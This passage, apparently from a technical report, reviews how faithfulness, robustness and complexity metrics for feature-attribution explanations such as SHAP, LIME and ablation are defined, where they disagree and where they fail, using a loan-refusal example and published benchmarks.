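### Infidelity and correlation

The metrics so far use only the order of the features or the set at the top. But an attribution also contains numbers, and one can treat those as predictions. If debt has an attribution of 0.40, removing it should lower the score by 0.40. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined infidelity as the average squared error of such predictions:

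infidelity = average over I of (Σ φᵢIᵢ − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

In this formula, φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and I is a perturbation, the list of amounts the evaluator subtracts from each feature. A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. In the loan example, I is 1 for each removed feature and 0 for the others, so the predicted drop is the sum of the removed features' attributions.

| Features removed | Actual drop | Drop predicted by SHAP | Squared error | Drop predicted by ablation | Squared error |
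|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 0 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| D and M | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| D and A | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0 |
| M and A | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0 |
| All three | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.64 |

If an evaluator removes only one feature at a time, infidelity is 0 for ablation and about 0.107 for SHAP, so the misleading explanation gets a perfect score. Its error shows only when the evaluator removes debt and missed payment together, which gives ablation a squared error of 0.64. Averaging over all seven rows favors SHAP, at 0.091 against 0.183 for ablation. Without the last row, the two explanations tie at 0.107.

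The result in this example holds more generally. Yeh and colleagues proved that ablation is always the best possible explanation if the perturbations are single removals, and that Shapley values are best if the evaluator removes groups of features with the weights used to compute Shapley values. The choice of perturbations can therefore determine in advance which method scores best. A provider that uses SHAP and tests it with Shapley-weighted perturbations has mostly confirmed that its software computes SHAP values correctly. This is useful because the software usually approximates them, but it shows much less than the claim "our explanations are faithful" suggests.

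Infidelity also requires attributions in the right units. If the evaluator replaces an account balance of $4,000 with 0, the corresponding entry in I is 4,000, so the formula needs an attribution per dollar. A SHAP value is already the total contribution of the balance, so using it unchanged multiplies that total by 4,000 and makes the result meaningless. Yeh and colleagues show how to adapt the formula to totals, and advise against comparing per-unit attributions with totals.

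Other metrics use correlation instead of squared error. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, removed features, recorded how far the model's probability for its prediction dropped, and correlated the drops with the attributions. This metric is now known as the faithfulness estimate. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, extended the idea to groups of features of a fixed size:

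faithfulness correlation = corr over S of (Σ φᵢ for i in S, s(x) − s(x with S removed))

In the loan example, with groups of one, ablation scores +1 and SHAP scores −1, the worst possible result. With groups of two, the two scores swap. The reversal is complete because the example has only three features, two of which behave identically. A model with more features would usually give less extreme scores, but the group size can still change which explanation scores higher.

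Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the errors. SHAP gets its perfect +1 for groups of two even though it predicts a drop of 0.45 where the actual drop is 0.05. Doubling all the attributions would not change the score either. A high correlation is therefore evidence that larger attributions go with larger effects, but not that the attributions are the right size.

In practice, the evaluator can't try every group of features. Twenty features can form 184,756 groups of ten, so Bhatt and colleagues drew random samples and warned that the estimate may be inaccurate. Because the samples are random, two runs on the same explanation can return different scores.

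### Average and maximum sensitivity

Robustness metrics compare the explanation of an input x with the explanations of inputs z close to it:

maximum sensitivity = the largest distance between φ(x) and φ(z)

average sensitivity = the average distance between φ(x) and φ(z)

For both scores, lower is better, the lowest possible value is 0, and there is no fixed upper limit. The average describes typical behaviour, while the maximum can reveal a single neighbour with a completely different explanation. Papers define a neighbour differently. Bhatt and colleagues use only real data points for which the model gives the same output, while Yeh and colleagues allow any input within a chosen radius. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) generated 20 slightly altered copies of each input, with changes between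 0.01 and 0.05.

A second loan applicant is like the first except that she does not have high debt. The model gives her the same score, 0.95. Her SHAP values are (0, 0.80, 0.05), a distance of 0.57 from the first applicant's (0.40, 0.40, 0.05). The ablation explanation moves further, by 0.80. The change is correct, at least for SHAP, because the missed payment is now the only serious ground for refusal, though a provider might worry about such a large change between two people with identical scores.

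A lender could achieve perfect robustness by giving every applicant the same explanation, such as high debt. Its sensitivity would be 0, even though the explanation would be wrong for refused applicants who have no debt. Yeh and colleagues note that a constant explanation has the lowest sensitivity. Sensitivity is therefore informative only alongside a measure of faithfulness.

An explanation can be made less sensitive without becoming less faithful, though. On images of handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues averaged a simple gradient-based explanation over slightly altered copies of each image. This reduced its maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Much of the original instability was apparently noise. The sensitivity score does not distinguish such noise from real differences in how the model behaves on similar inputs.

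Yes/no features also make sensitivity hard to measure. The loan applicant's closest real neighbours are at a distance of 1. If the evaluator uses only real applicants within a smaller radius, there is nobody to compare her with, so every explanation gets a sensitivity of 0. If the evaluator adds small random noise instead, the test may include an applicant with a value of 0.97 for a missed payment, when the only possible values are 0 and 1.

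### Entropy of the attributions

Complexity metrics measure how widely an explanation spreads importance, on the grounds that people struggle with long lists of factors. Bhatt and colleagues convert each attribution into a share of the total, ignoring plus and minus signs, and compute the entropy of the shares:

pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σ|φⱼ|

complexity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

A lower score means a simpler explanation. The score is 0 if one feature has all the importance, and its maximum is the natural logarithm of the number of features, reached when all have equal shares. SHAP's shares for the loan applicant are about 47%, 47% and 6%, which gives 0.88 out of a possible 1.10. Ablation gives all the importance to the short history, so its explanation gets 0, the simplest score possible, even though it leaves out both main grounds.

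The maximum entropy depends on the number of features, which makes systems difficult to compare. Pereira and colleagues tested datasets with between 4 and 1,776 features, so the highest possible entropy ranged from 1.39 to 7.48. An entropy of 1.3 would be close to the maximum for the dataset with 4 features but low for the one with 1,776.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) calls entropy computationally convenient but cautions that it may not match what people find complex. It also presents Nguyen and Martínez's alternative, effective complexity, which is the fewest top features one can keep while the model's loss stays within a set tolerance. A simplified version for the loan applicant could require the score to stay within 0.10 of the original. SHAP then needs one feature, since debt alone gives 0.90, while ablation needs two, since its top feature alone gives only 0.15. This reverses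 the order given by entropy.

### Localisation, axioms and the Quantus library

Localisation metrics test whether an explanation points to the part of the input where a person would expect the evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues describe the pointing game, in which an explanation scores a hit if its most important pixel lies inside a box people have drawn around the object. They also point out that an accurate explanation can fail such tests. If a model recognises cars by the road beneath them, an accurate explanation will highlight the road and miss the box. Localisation metrics therefore measure agreement with people's expectations more than faithfulness. These metrics also make little sense for loan data, which has no spatial layout.

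Axiomatic tests check whether attributions obey a mathematical rule. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list several, including completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference output. SHAP passes in the loan example, since 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.85. Ablation fails because its attributions add up to only 0.05. The test takes very little computation, yet it catches what infidelity with single removals missed. Passing it proves little, because an explanation that gave all 0.85 to the short history would pass too. Another axiom, called "sensitivity", requires a nonzero attribution for any feature that changes the prediction. It is unrelated to the sensitivity metrics for robustness.

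Many evaluators use existing software to compute these metrics. Quantus, an open-source Python library, contains more than 30 of them in six categories: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, axiomatic metrics and randomisation. The randomisation category covers tests of whether explanations change when someone scrambles the model's parameters. Pereira and colleagues count far more evaluation metrics in Quantus than in rival libraries such as Captum and AIX360, which mainly generate explanations.

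A shared library such as Quantus reduces programming errors and makes results easier to reproduce, but the user still has to choose the settings. Its documentation shows that a single parameter, such as the value that replaces a pixel, can influence the ranking of explanation methods. Some metrics also need adapting. Pereira and colleagues wanted to use Selectivity, a metric similar to deletion, on tabular data. Quantus implements it only for images, so they reformatted each row as an image in which every feature was a pixel. Naming the library is therefore not enough to describe an evaluation.

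### What the evaluator has to fix first

The provider's faithfulness score of 0.9 can now be read in several ways, and some of them are alarming. For a model whose output lies between 0 and 1, like the loan model, 0.9 would mean the following:

| Metric | Better | Meaning of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate or correlation | Higher | Larger attributions go closely with larger effects |
| Comprehensiveness | Higher | Removing the named features wipes out nearly the whole score |
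| Insertion area | Higher | The score recovers almost at once |
| Sufficiency | Lower | The named features alone reproduce almost none of the score |
| Deletion area | Lower | The score hardly falls until nearly everything is gone |
| Infidelity | Lower | The predicted drops are typically off by about 0.95 |

A metric's name only partly specifies how an explanation is scored. Shanklin and colleagues divide faithfulness metrics into three components, together called a faithfulness specification: the inputs the evaluator compares, what counts as agreement between the explanation and the model, and how the results are combined. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't determine these components, so the evaluator has to justify them by how the explanation will be used. In practice, the evaluator has to make at least four decisions and should make them before seeing any scores.

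Comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's score when features are removed, can differ for the same model, applicant and explanation depending on the values that replace those features. Sarpong and Commey list zero, the population average and random draws from the training data among the common choices. Suppose that 30% of applicants have high debt and, independently, 30% have missed a payment. Removing both features from the refused applicant lowers her score by 0.80 if the replacement value is 0. With the average, 0.3, the drop is 0.56, although no real applicant has that value for either feature. With random draws, the average drop is 0.39, because about half of the substitutes have at least one of the two problems.

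No replacement value is neutral, not even a grey patch in an image. Petsiuk and colleagues warned that an oval region on a plain background could lead a classifier to identify a balloon. They used constant values for deletion and a blurred background for insertion, which raised the insertion scores of all the methods they compared. Some metrics instead require retraining the model without the removed features, which takes much more computing time.

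The evaluator has to choose the perturbations, which means deciding which features to remove together and how often to count each combination. Removing one feature at a time takes little computation, but it misses features that can stand in for each other, as debt and missed payments do in the loan model. Credit data probably contains many such overlaps, so an evaluation there should include joint removals. Twenty features have more than a million possible combinations, so the evaluator also has to choose a sample and report its size. For sensitivity, the evaluator has to decide how far the neighbours may be from the original input.

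In the loan example, increasing **the number of features kept (k)** from one to two reversed the ranking for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. It seems sensible to set k to the number of features the recipient will see. If the bank's letter gives two reasons, a score for the top five features applies to an explanation the applicant never receives.

Scores are averages over perturbations, values of k and usually many people. Suppose the lender refuses 100 applicants, of whom 90 have either high debt or a missed payment and 10 have high debt, a missed payment and a short history. For the 90, ablation predicts the effect of every removal correctly, so its infidelity is 0. For the other 10, it is 0.183, averaged over the seven removals in the table. The average over all 100 is 0.018, which looks excellent even though those 10 applicants get explanations that leave out both of the main reasons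 for their refusal.

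## Do different metrics agree about the same explanation?

Explanation methods can give different reasons for the same output, as SHAP and feature ablation did for the loan applicant. A provider can use a faithfulness metric to choose between them, but metrics can also rank the same explanations differently, as sufficiency and comprehensiveness did. When they do, the choice of explanation depends on which metric the provider picked. Recent evidence suggests that several faithfulness metrics agree fairly well about which explanation methods are better on average. The evidence on individual explanations is older and more limited, and it suggests much less agreement.

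### When methods give different reasons

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies, all of whom used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had encountered explanations that contradicted each other. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from two methods were not comparable, and instead compared which features ranked highest, their order, and whether each counted for or against the result. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal disagree about whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusal.

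The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that used seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that features near the top of one method's ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other's. The methods disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 features, perhaps partly because a longer list can be ordered in more ways. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP, a common approximation of SHAP, had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, but two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

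In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with these methods and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. The study was small and is almost five years old, so the percentage is weak evidence of current practice.

Sarpong and Commey trace much of this disagreement to mathematical choices that users rarely see. For example, a SHAP program has to replace the values of features it treats as "absent". It can draw the new values without regard to the applicant's other data, or draw values that fit that data. The two approaches give the same result only if the features are independent, and income and account balance are not independent. Two SHAP programs can therefore explain the same refusal differently even if neither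 contains a mistake.

Agreement between explanation methods does not prove faithfulness either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to control how much the methods disagree when they train a model. A provider that reports agreement between LIME and SHAP may therefore have trained its model to make them agree.

### How reliable are the metrics?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) borrows its approach from psychological testing, where a valid test has to be reliable. If a metric gives erratic results, it can't be measuring faithfulness well. But a reliable metric may still be invalid, because it can be consistently wrong. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses two of the checks, also stresses this point.

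The researchers used one image classifier and 10,000 test images. They scored four explanation methods, plus an edge detector that traces outlines in the picture and knows nothing about the classifier. They treated each image as a judge that ranks the methods, and measured how far the judges agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means every image produces the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings look random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest alpha was 0.48, for AOPC, the average drop in the model's score as pixels are removed. Without the edge detector, which was easy to rank, the highest was 0.37. The faithfulness estimate reached at most 0.18.

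The metrics also disagreed. For SHAP explanations, the correlation across images between the faithfulness estimate and AOPC was 0.00, and for the other methods it was between 0.11 and 0.34. Even two versions of AOPC that differed only in replacing pixels with the average colour or random colours had correlations of 0.57 to 0.77. When the researchers removed the least relevant pixels first instead of the most relevant, the ranking of methods reversed, and the edge detector was among the best. The edge detector gives low relevance to large areas of uniform colour, and painting over them removes little information needed for classification.

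Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong, since they tested only one model on one task. A low alpha may also reflect real differences between the methods, with one explaining pictures of frogs better and another pictures of trucks. Either way, a method's average score is a poor guide for anyone relying on a single explanation, because it doesn't reliably predict how faithful that explanation will be.

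### Better agreement on averages

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, covering 13 explanation methods, 17 metrics, eight datasets and four models that read documents such as receipts, forms and letters. It ranks the explanation methods by each metric and computes the correlations between the rankings.

Five faithfulness metrics, including AOPC, sufficiency, the faithfulness estimate and faithfulness correlation, correlated strongly with each other. A sixth, Sensitivity-N, had moderate correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with other faithfulness metrics. Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with any of the others. Three complexity metrics, including entropy, had moderate correlations of about 0.54 to 0.66 with each other, but effective complexity was almost unrelated to them. The loan example showed the same split between entropy and effective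 complexity.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones because Tomsett and colleagues compared scores for individual images, while Saifullah and colleagues compared rankings of whole methods. If a method performs badly on most documents, most metrics will rank it low, even if they disagree about any particular document. Nearly all the metrics that remove features also used the same replacement values and the same grouping of words and image patches, which removed one common source of disagreement and may have made the rankings more similar. Many of the differences between explanation methods were not statistically significant, so a provider shouldn't make much of its method being ranked third rather than fifth.

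The two metrics that matched no other metric seem to have failed for practical reasons. Monotonicity is a pass-or-fail test, and slight noise was enough to make an explanation fail, so most explanations scored 0. Infidelity gave nearly identical scores to almost all the methods. Saifullah and colleagues used a version of infidelity that adds random noise to the input, so their result isn't evidence against the version that removes features.

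### Scores on 32 tabular datasets

The benchmark by Pereira and colleagues is closer to the credit case because it uses tabular data, as loan applications do. They trained three kinds of model on 32 datasets and explained the outputs with LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation. They grouped the results by the models' F1 score, a measure of predictive performance, in bands of five percentage points. The ranges below show the lowest and highest band averages for cases that all three models predicted correctly.

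| Metric | Better | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | Higher | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Selectivity | Lower | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Average sensitivity | Lower | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.07 to 0.64 |
| Entropy | Lower | 2.43 to 4.43 | 2.57 to 4.69 | 1.48 to 3.10 |

Kernel SHAP does better than LIME on faithfulness and worse on sensitivity, which is unsurprising because these are different properties. The disagreement between the first two rows is more troubling, because both metrics are supposed to measure faithfulness. Ablation is far ahead on the faithfulness estimate, but the three methods score almost the same on selectivity, which removes features in order of importance. In the lowest band, selectivity puts them in the opposite order, with 0.632 for LIME, 0.634 for Kernel SHAP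 and 0.635 for ablation, though such small gaps probably mean nothing.

Pereira and colleagues suggest that ablation scores so well on the faithfulness estimate because the method and the metric use similar logic. In the loan example, the same overlap gave the misleading ablation explanation a perfect score. A faithfulness estimate of 0.9 is therefore very weak evidence that a provider's ablation explanations are faithful.

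The scores also hardly depended on whether the model was right. In the band from 70% to 75%, Kernel SHAP's average faithfulness estimate was 0.45 for cases that all three models predicted correctly and 0.46 for cases that all three got wrong. LIME's averages differed more, but correct predictions scored higher in some bands and wrong ones in others. A faithful explanation of a mistake should describe how the model made it, so the lack of a clear difference isn't a defect.

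Pereira and colleagues think that dataset complexity matters more. Their clearest evidence is a correlation of 0.71 between the number of features and the entropy of the explanations, but part of this correlation arises because having more features allows a higher entropy. The other metrics were less strongly linked to the number of features, and the researchers' view that complicated decision boundaries explain the rest is an interpretation. Still, it would be unwise to compare faithfulness scores from different datasets.

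### Inputs the model has never seen

When a metric removes features, the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph that is mostly grey or an applicant with a high income and zeros everywhere else. The model's score may then fall because the model has lost useful information or only because the input is strange, and the metric can't distinguish between the two causes.

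Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that unfamiliar inputs alone can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Their classifier recognised 76.68% of ordinary test photographs, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value. New models trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information, so the original model's accuracy fell mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

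Their solution is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute attributions for every image in the training and test data.
2. In each image, replace a set share of the pixels with the highest attributions.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better explanation method. By this measure, the basic methods tested were no better than a random choice of pixels, and only two methods that combine many noisy copies of an explanation clearly beat it.

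Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but the new model is not the one the explanations describe. Suppose a credit model relies on the applicant's postcode and ignores the average income in her neighbourhood, which carries almost the same information. An explanation that names the postcode is then correct. But if the evaluator removes the postcode and retrains, the new model can switch to neighbourhood income and lose little accuracy, so ROAR would give the correct explanation a low score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They recommend removing different shares of the features and looking for the point where accuracy suddenly drops, which can reveal such substitutes.

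*GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. The applicant needs to know why the bank's model refused her, and another model trained on the same data might have based its decision on other features. ROAR also can't score her individual explanation, because it gives one result for a whole method. Tomsett and colleagues left it out of their study partly for that reason.

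A method's ROAR score can improve while its explanations become less informative about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map itself, so it can't add any information about the model. Yet it improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons for ROAR and 78 of 81 for a variant called ROAD. This is probably because blurring makes the test remove pixels in solid patches, which destroys more of the picture. When pixels were chosen without using the model, removing one random rectangle that covered half of each bird photograph reduced accuracy to 28%, while removing the same number of scattered pixels left it at 71%.

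This bias doesn't arise in a lender's tables, which have no neighbouring pixels to blur. But Song and colleagues also prove the general point with a two-feature example in which one feature determines the correct answer. An explanation that always names that feature gets the best possible ROAR score, whatever the model does.

Saifullah and colleagues deal with unfamiliar inputs without retraining. They tried several replacement values for each type of input and kept those that harmed the model's performance least. They reason that all the candidates remove information, so any extra harm probably comes from the input being unfamiliar to the model. This method takes much less computation than ROAR and tests the model being explained rather than a retrained one. However, a replacement may seem harmless because it leaves some of the information in place.

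### Tests with known answers

With most real models, nobody knows the correct explanation, so there is nothing to check a metric against. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by hand, each with a single known behaviour, such as one feature cancelling another. They worked out the correct attributions and measured how far each explanation method's attributions were from them.

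Nearly every method was perfect on a model that only adds up weighted features. On other models, the best method depended on how the model combined its features. When features interacted, DeepLIFT, which traces contributions backwards through a network, made no error, while Shapley value sampling had an average squared error of 0.073. When features cancelled each other, sampling had the lower error, at 0.055 against DeepLIFT's 0.175. Kernel SHAP had an error of 0.470 on the same test, although it and sampling both estimate Shapley values. A provider that says it "uses SHAP" should therefore say which approximation it uses.

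The tests also exposed a software problem. DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on a model where it should have had almost none. Lee and colleagues found that the popular Captum library applied a normalisation step in a different place than the method's inventors recommended. With the step in the recommended place, the error was zero. A metric that only ranks methods might have shown that DeepLIFT did badly, but not that the code was the cause.

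XAI-Units tests explanation methods, so it doesn't directly establish which metrics to trust. Performance on its tiny hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones. Its known answers also depend on the choice by Lee and colleagues to derive them by replacing features with a reference value, usually 0. For Boolean formulas in general, which combine true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not", they offer no correct attributions and use infidelity instead. The loan model shows why this is hard. Its formula is completely known, but the correct attribution for high debt could be 0.40 or 0, depending on what we decide an attribution should measure.

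### An incomplete requirement

Shanklin and colleagues base their account of faithfulness on this gap. They call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if there is at least one model, one input and one pair of explanations that the metrics rank in opposite orders. One such case is enough, so two metrics can be rank-non-equivalent and still agree on most explanations, as many of the metrics in *DocXEval* may do.

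In their view, metrics conflict because the requirement that an explanation be faithful is incomplete. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and accuracy needs a definite claim to check. A list of reasons doesn't supply one. If the bank names high debt, it could mean that the model would have approved the applicant without the debt, or that the debt alone was enough to refuse her. In the loan example, only the latter is true. Each metric settles the matter through its faithfulness specification: what it compares, what counts as agreement and how it combines the results. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight metrics in this form and sorted them into three groups:

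| Claim under test | Inputs compared with the original | Favourable result | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attributions track changes in the score | Inputs with various features changed | Predicted and actual changes match | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| The output depends on the named features | Inputs without those features | The score falls | Comprehensiveness, AOPC |
| The named features support the output | Inputs with only those features | The score stays high | Sufficiency, insertion |

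Seven of the eight metrics average their results, while faithfulness correlation computes a correlation. ROAR does not fit the scheme because it changes the model as well as the input.

Some researchers draw the harsher conclusion from the same disagreements that many metrics are bad measurements. Shanklin and colleagues quote an earlier verdict that some "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They reply that their rewritten metrics reproduce the original rankings exactly, so the metrics must differ in what they define and not in how well they compute it. This reply is weaker than it looks, because different formulas could still be rough instruments for one underlying property. A mercury thermometer and an electrical one both measure temperature, one through the length of a column and the other through the resistance of a wire.

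The argument about missing claims is more convincing. Better measurement would not remove the conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness in the loan example, since both calculations were already correct. But this doesn't show that every conflict comes from a missing claim. A monotonicity test that nearly every explanation fails and a metric that gives a high score to an edge detector are poor instruments regardless of the explanation's claim. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, such as the replacement value, could belong to either the claim or the measurement.

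### What an auditor should do about it

If the metrics all measure one property imperfectly, the auditor needs to test each of them. She can repeat the evaluation, change the replacement values and include a control explanation produced without using the model, then discard any metric that gives erratic results or scores the control well. Tomsett and colleagues recommend running such checks on one's own data and model, and not relying on a single metric. On this view, agreement among the remaining metrics is reassuring, and averaging them may be reasonable.

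If Shanklin and colleagues are right, she has to start with what the recipient will learn from the explanation. Suppose the bank's letter cites high debt, and the applicant takes this to mean that paying off the debt would have changed the result. She can check that claim by removing the debt, but not by measuring sufficiency. Averaging the two metrics would be a mistake because it would hide useful disagreement between them. Good sufficiency with poor comprehensiveness suggests that the refusal had another basis that the letter doesn't mention.

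These approaches work best in sequence. The auditor can identify the claim in the explanation, choose a metric that tests it, and then check whether that metric is reliable for this model. However, a provider can look at its scores first and then find a justification for the most flattering metric. Shanklin and colleagues want evaluators to report their specification and the reasons for it, but in their own case study of US credit notices, the setting justified only some of the choices. Where a choice remains open, the auditor can ask for the score under each reasonable option. If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.4 when the replacement value changes from zero to the average balance, she should know that before relying on either number.

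## What does a good score show about how a model reaches its outputs?

A list of reasons for refusing an applicant may describe how the model responds to changes in that applicant's data, how it treats applicants in general, or the steps the program took to reach its output. The usual faithfulness metrics test only the first of these, which is the narrowest claim.

The loan model with three features shows why. It adds 0.80 to the refusal score if the applicant has high debt, a missed payment or both. A programmer could implement this as a formula that always reads both the debt and the missed payment. Or she could write a decision tree that checks for high debt first, adds 0.80 if it finds any, and checks for a missed payment only if it doesn't. The two programs give every applicant the same score. But if an applicant has both problems, the tree never reads the missed payment, so a letter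 saying that the model took it into account would be true only of the formula.

Infidelity, comprehensiveness and deletion use only the model's outputs, so their scores are identical for both programs. SHAP also gives both programs the same attributions. Sarpong and Commey list "implementation invariance" as one of the axioms for attribution methods, which means that models that behave identically must receive identical attributions. A method that satisfies this axiom cannot describe a model's internal computation, however well it scores.

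| Claim | Example | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation matches the model near this case | Without the debt and the missed payment, her score would fall by 0.80 | Most faithfulness metrics |
| It describes the model's behaviour in general | High debt alone leads to refusal, whoever the applicant is | Running the model on many other applicants |
| It describes the internal computation | The program found high debt and never read the missed payment | Inspecting the program |

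A faithfulness score averaged over thousands of applicants still measures only how well each explanation fits its own case. Because it doesn't test whether one applicant's explanation holds for another, it isn't evidence for a general claim about the model.

Evaluators can better check whether an explanation reflects a model's internal computation if they use a model they already understand. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes a "white box check", in which evaluators train a readable model, apply the explanation method as if the model were opaque, and compare the explanation with the model's known reasoning. The hand-built networks in XAI-Units serve a similar purpose. A method that passes may still fail on the bank's model, which is probably much more complicated.

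### Does the explanation depend on the model at all?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a more basic test for neural networks. The test replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer from the output down, and recomputes the explanation. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned. In a companion test, the researchers trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its explanations with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

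The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. The plain gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, while Grad-CAM produces a coarser map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed when the network's weights became random. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, and they had seemed convincing because they traced the objects in the picture.

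For Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input, the result depended on how the original and new attributions were compared. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the correlation between the attributions fell to zero almost immediately when it took their signs into account. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken the explanation of a partly randomized network for that of the trained one.

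Guided backpropagation's original failure may have had more to do with the task than with the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a handwritten digit is often the only thing in its image, so even a random network's map might highlight it. They added shapes to the images and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network.

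Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that passing the test can also be misleading. The test usually rewards low similarity between the two explanations, and random noise has very low similarity to anything, so a noisy method can score better than an accurate one.

Binder and colleagues showed that a faithful explanation should sometimes stay similar when part of the model is randomised. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so a pixel that the lower layers ignore remains irrelevant. In one network with "skip connections", which carry signals past a layer unchanged, randomising a single layer left many outputs close to their original values. On tests that blurred the most important regions of an image, guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient methods that do better on the randomisation test.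 Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether the model affects the explanation at all, not to rank methods that pass.

Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Smooth MPRT (the initials stand for "model parameter randomisation test") uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise. Efficient MPRT avoids comparing two explanations for similarity and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes once all the weights are random. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the formula:

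Efficient MPRT = (complexity after randomisation − original complexity) / original complexity

Hedström et al. report better reliability for both versions, but the repairs don't work for every explanation method. In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026), the original test and both repaired versions gave values at or near zero for Grad-CAM, whatever the network or its accuracy. The paper treats lower values as better for all three, yet concludes that these metrics are unsuitable for Grad-CAM. It is also hard to read all the low values as good, because near-zero similarity suggests that the explanation changed completely, while a near-zero rise in complexity gives no sign that it changed.

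Passing the randomisation test would prove very little for a credit model explained with SHAP. SHAP values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference output, so they have to change whenever that difference changes. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) classifies the test as a measure of fidelity, but an explanation can depend on the model and still describe it wrongly. The test is more useful for methods that process a network's internal signals, because these can produce attractive pictures that hardly depend on the model.

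### What a SHAP value leaves open

Even if the explanation depends on the model and its numbers are exact, the applicant may not be able to tell from it whether a larger account balance would help her. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP values are not a reliable way to answer such questions for complex models.

The theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies both completeness and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the reference output. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

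If a model uses only the account balance, completeness makes the balance's SHAP value equal to the applicant's refusal score minus the average score. An applicant who scores 0.70 when the average is 0.50 has a SHAP value of 0.20, whether saving another $1,000 would lower her score, raise it or leave it unchanged. Two lenders' models might produce identical scores for each applicant with a balance between $3,000 and $5,000, including her, but give her different SHAP values because they score customers with $50,000 differently and so have different averages. Linearity extends this example to models with more features.

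The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously around the applicant's value and that some of the reference data lie outside the range in question. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes ones that combine any behaviour near the applicant with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which neural networks of moderate size can do. Bilodeau and colleagues note that the result extends to features with many separate values. An account balance fits these conditions, but a yes/no feature such as a missed payment doesn't.

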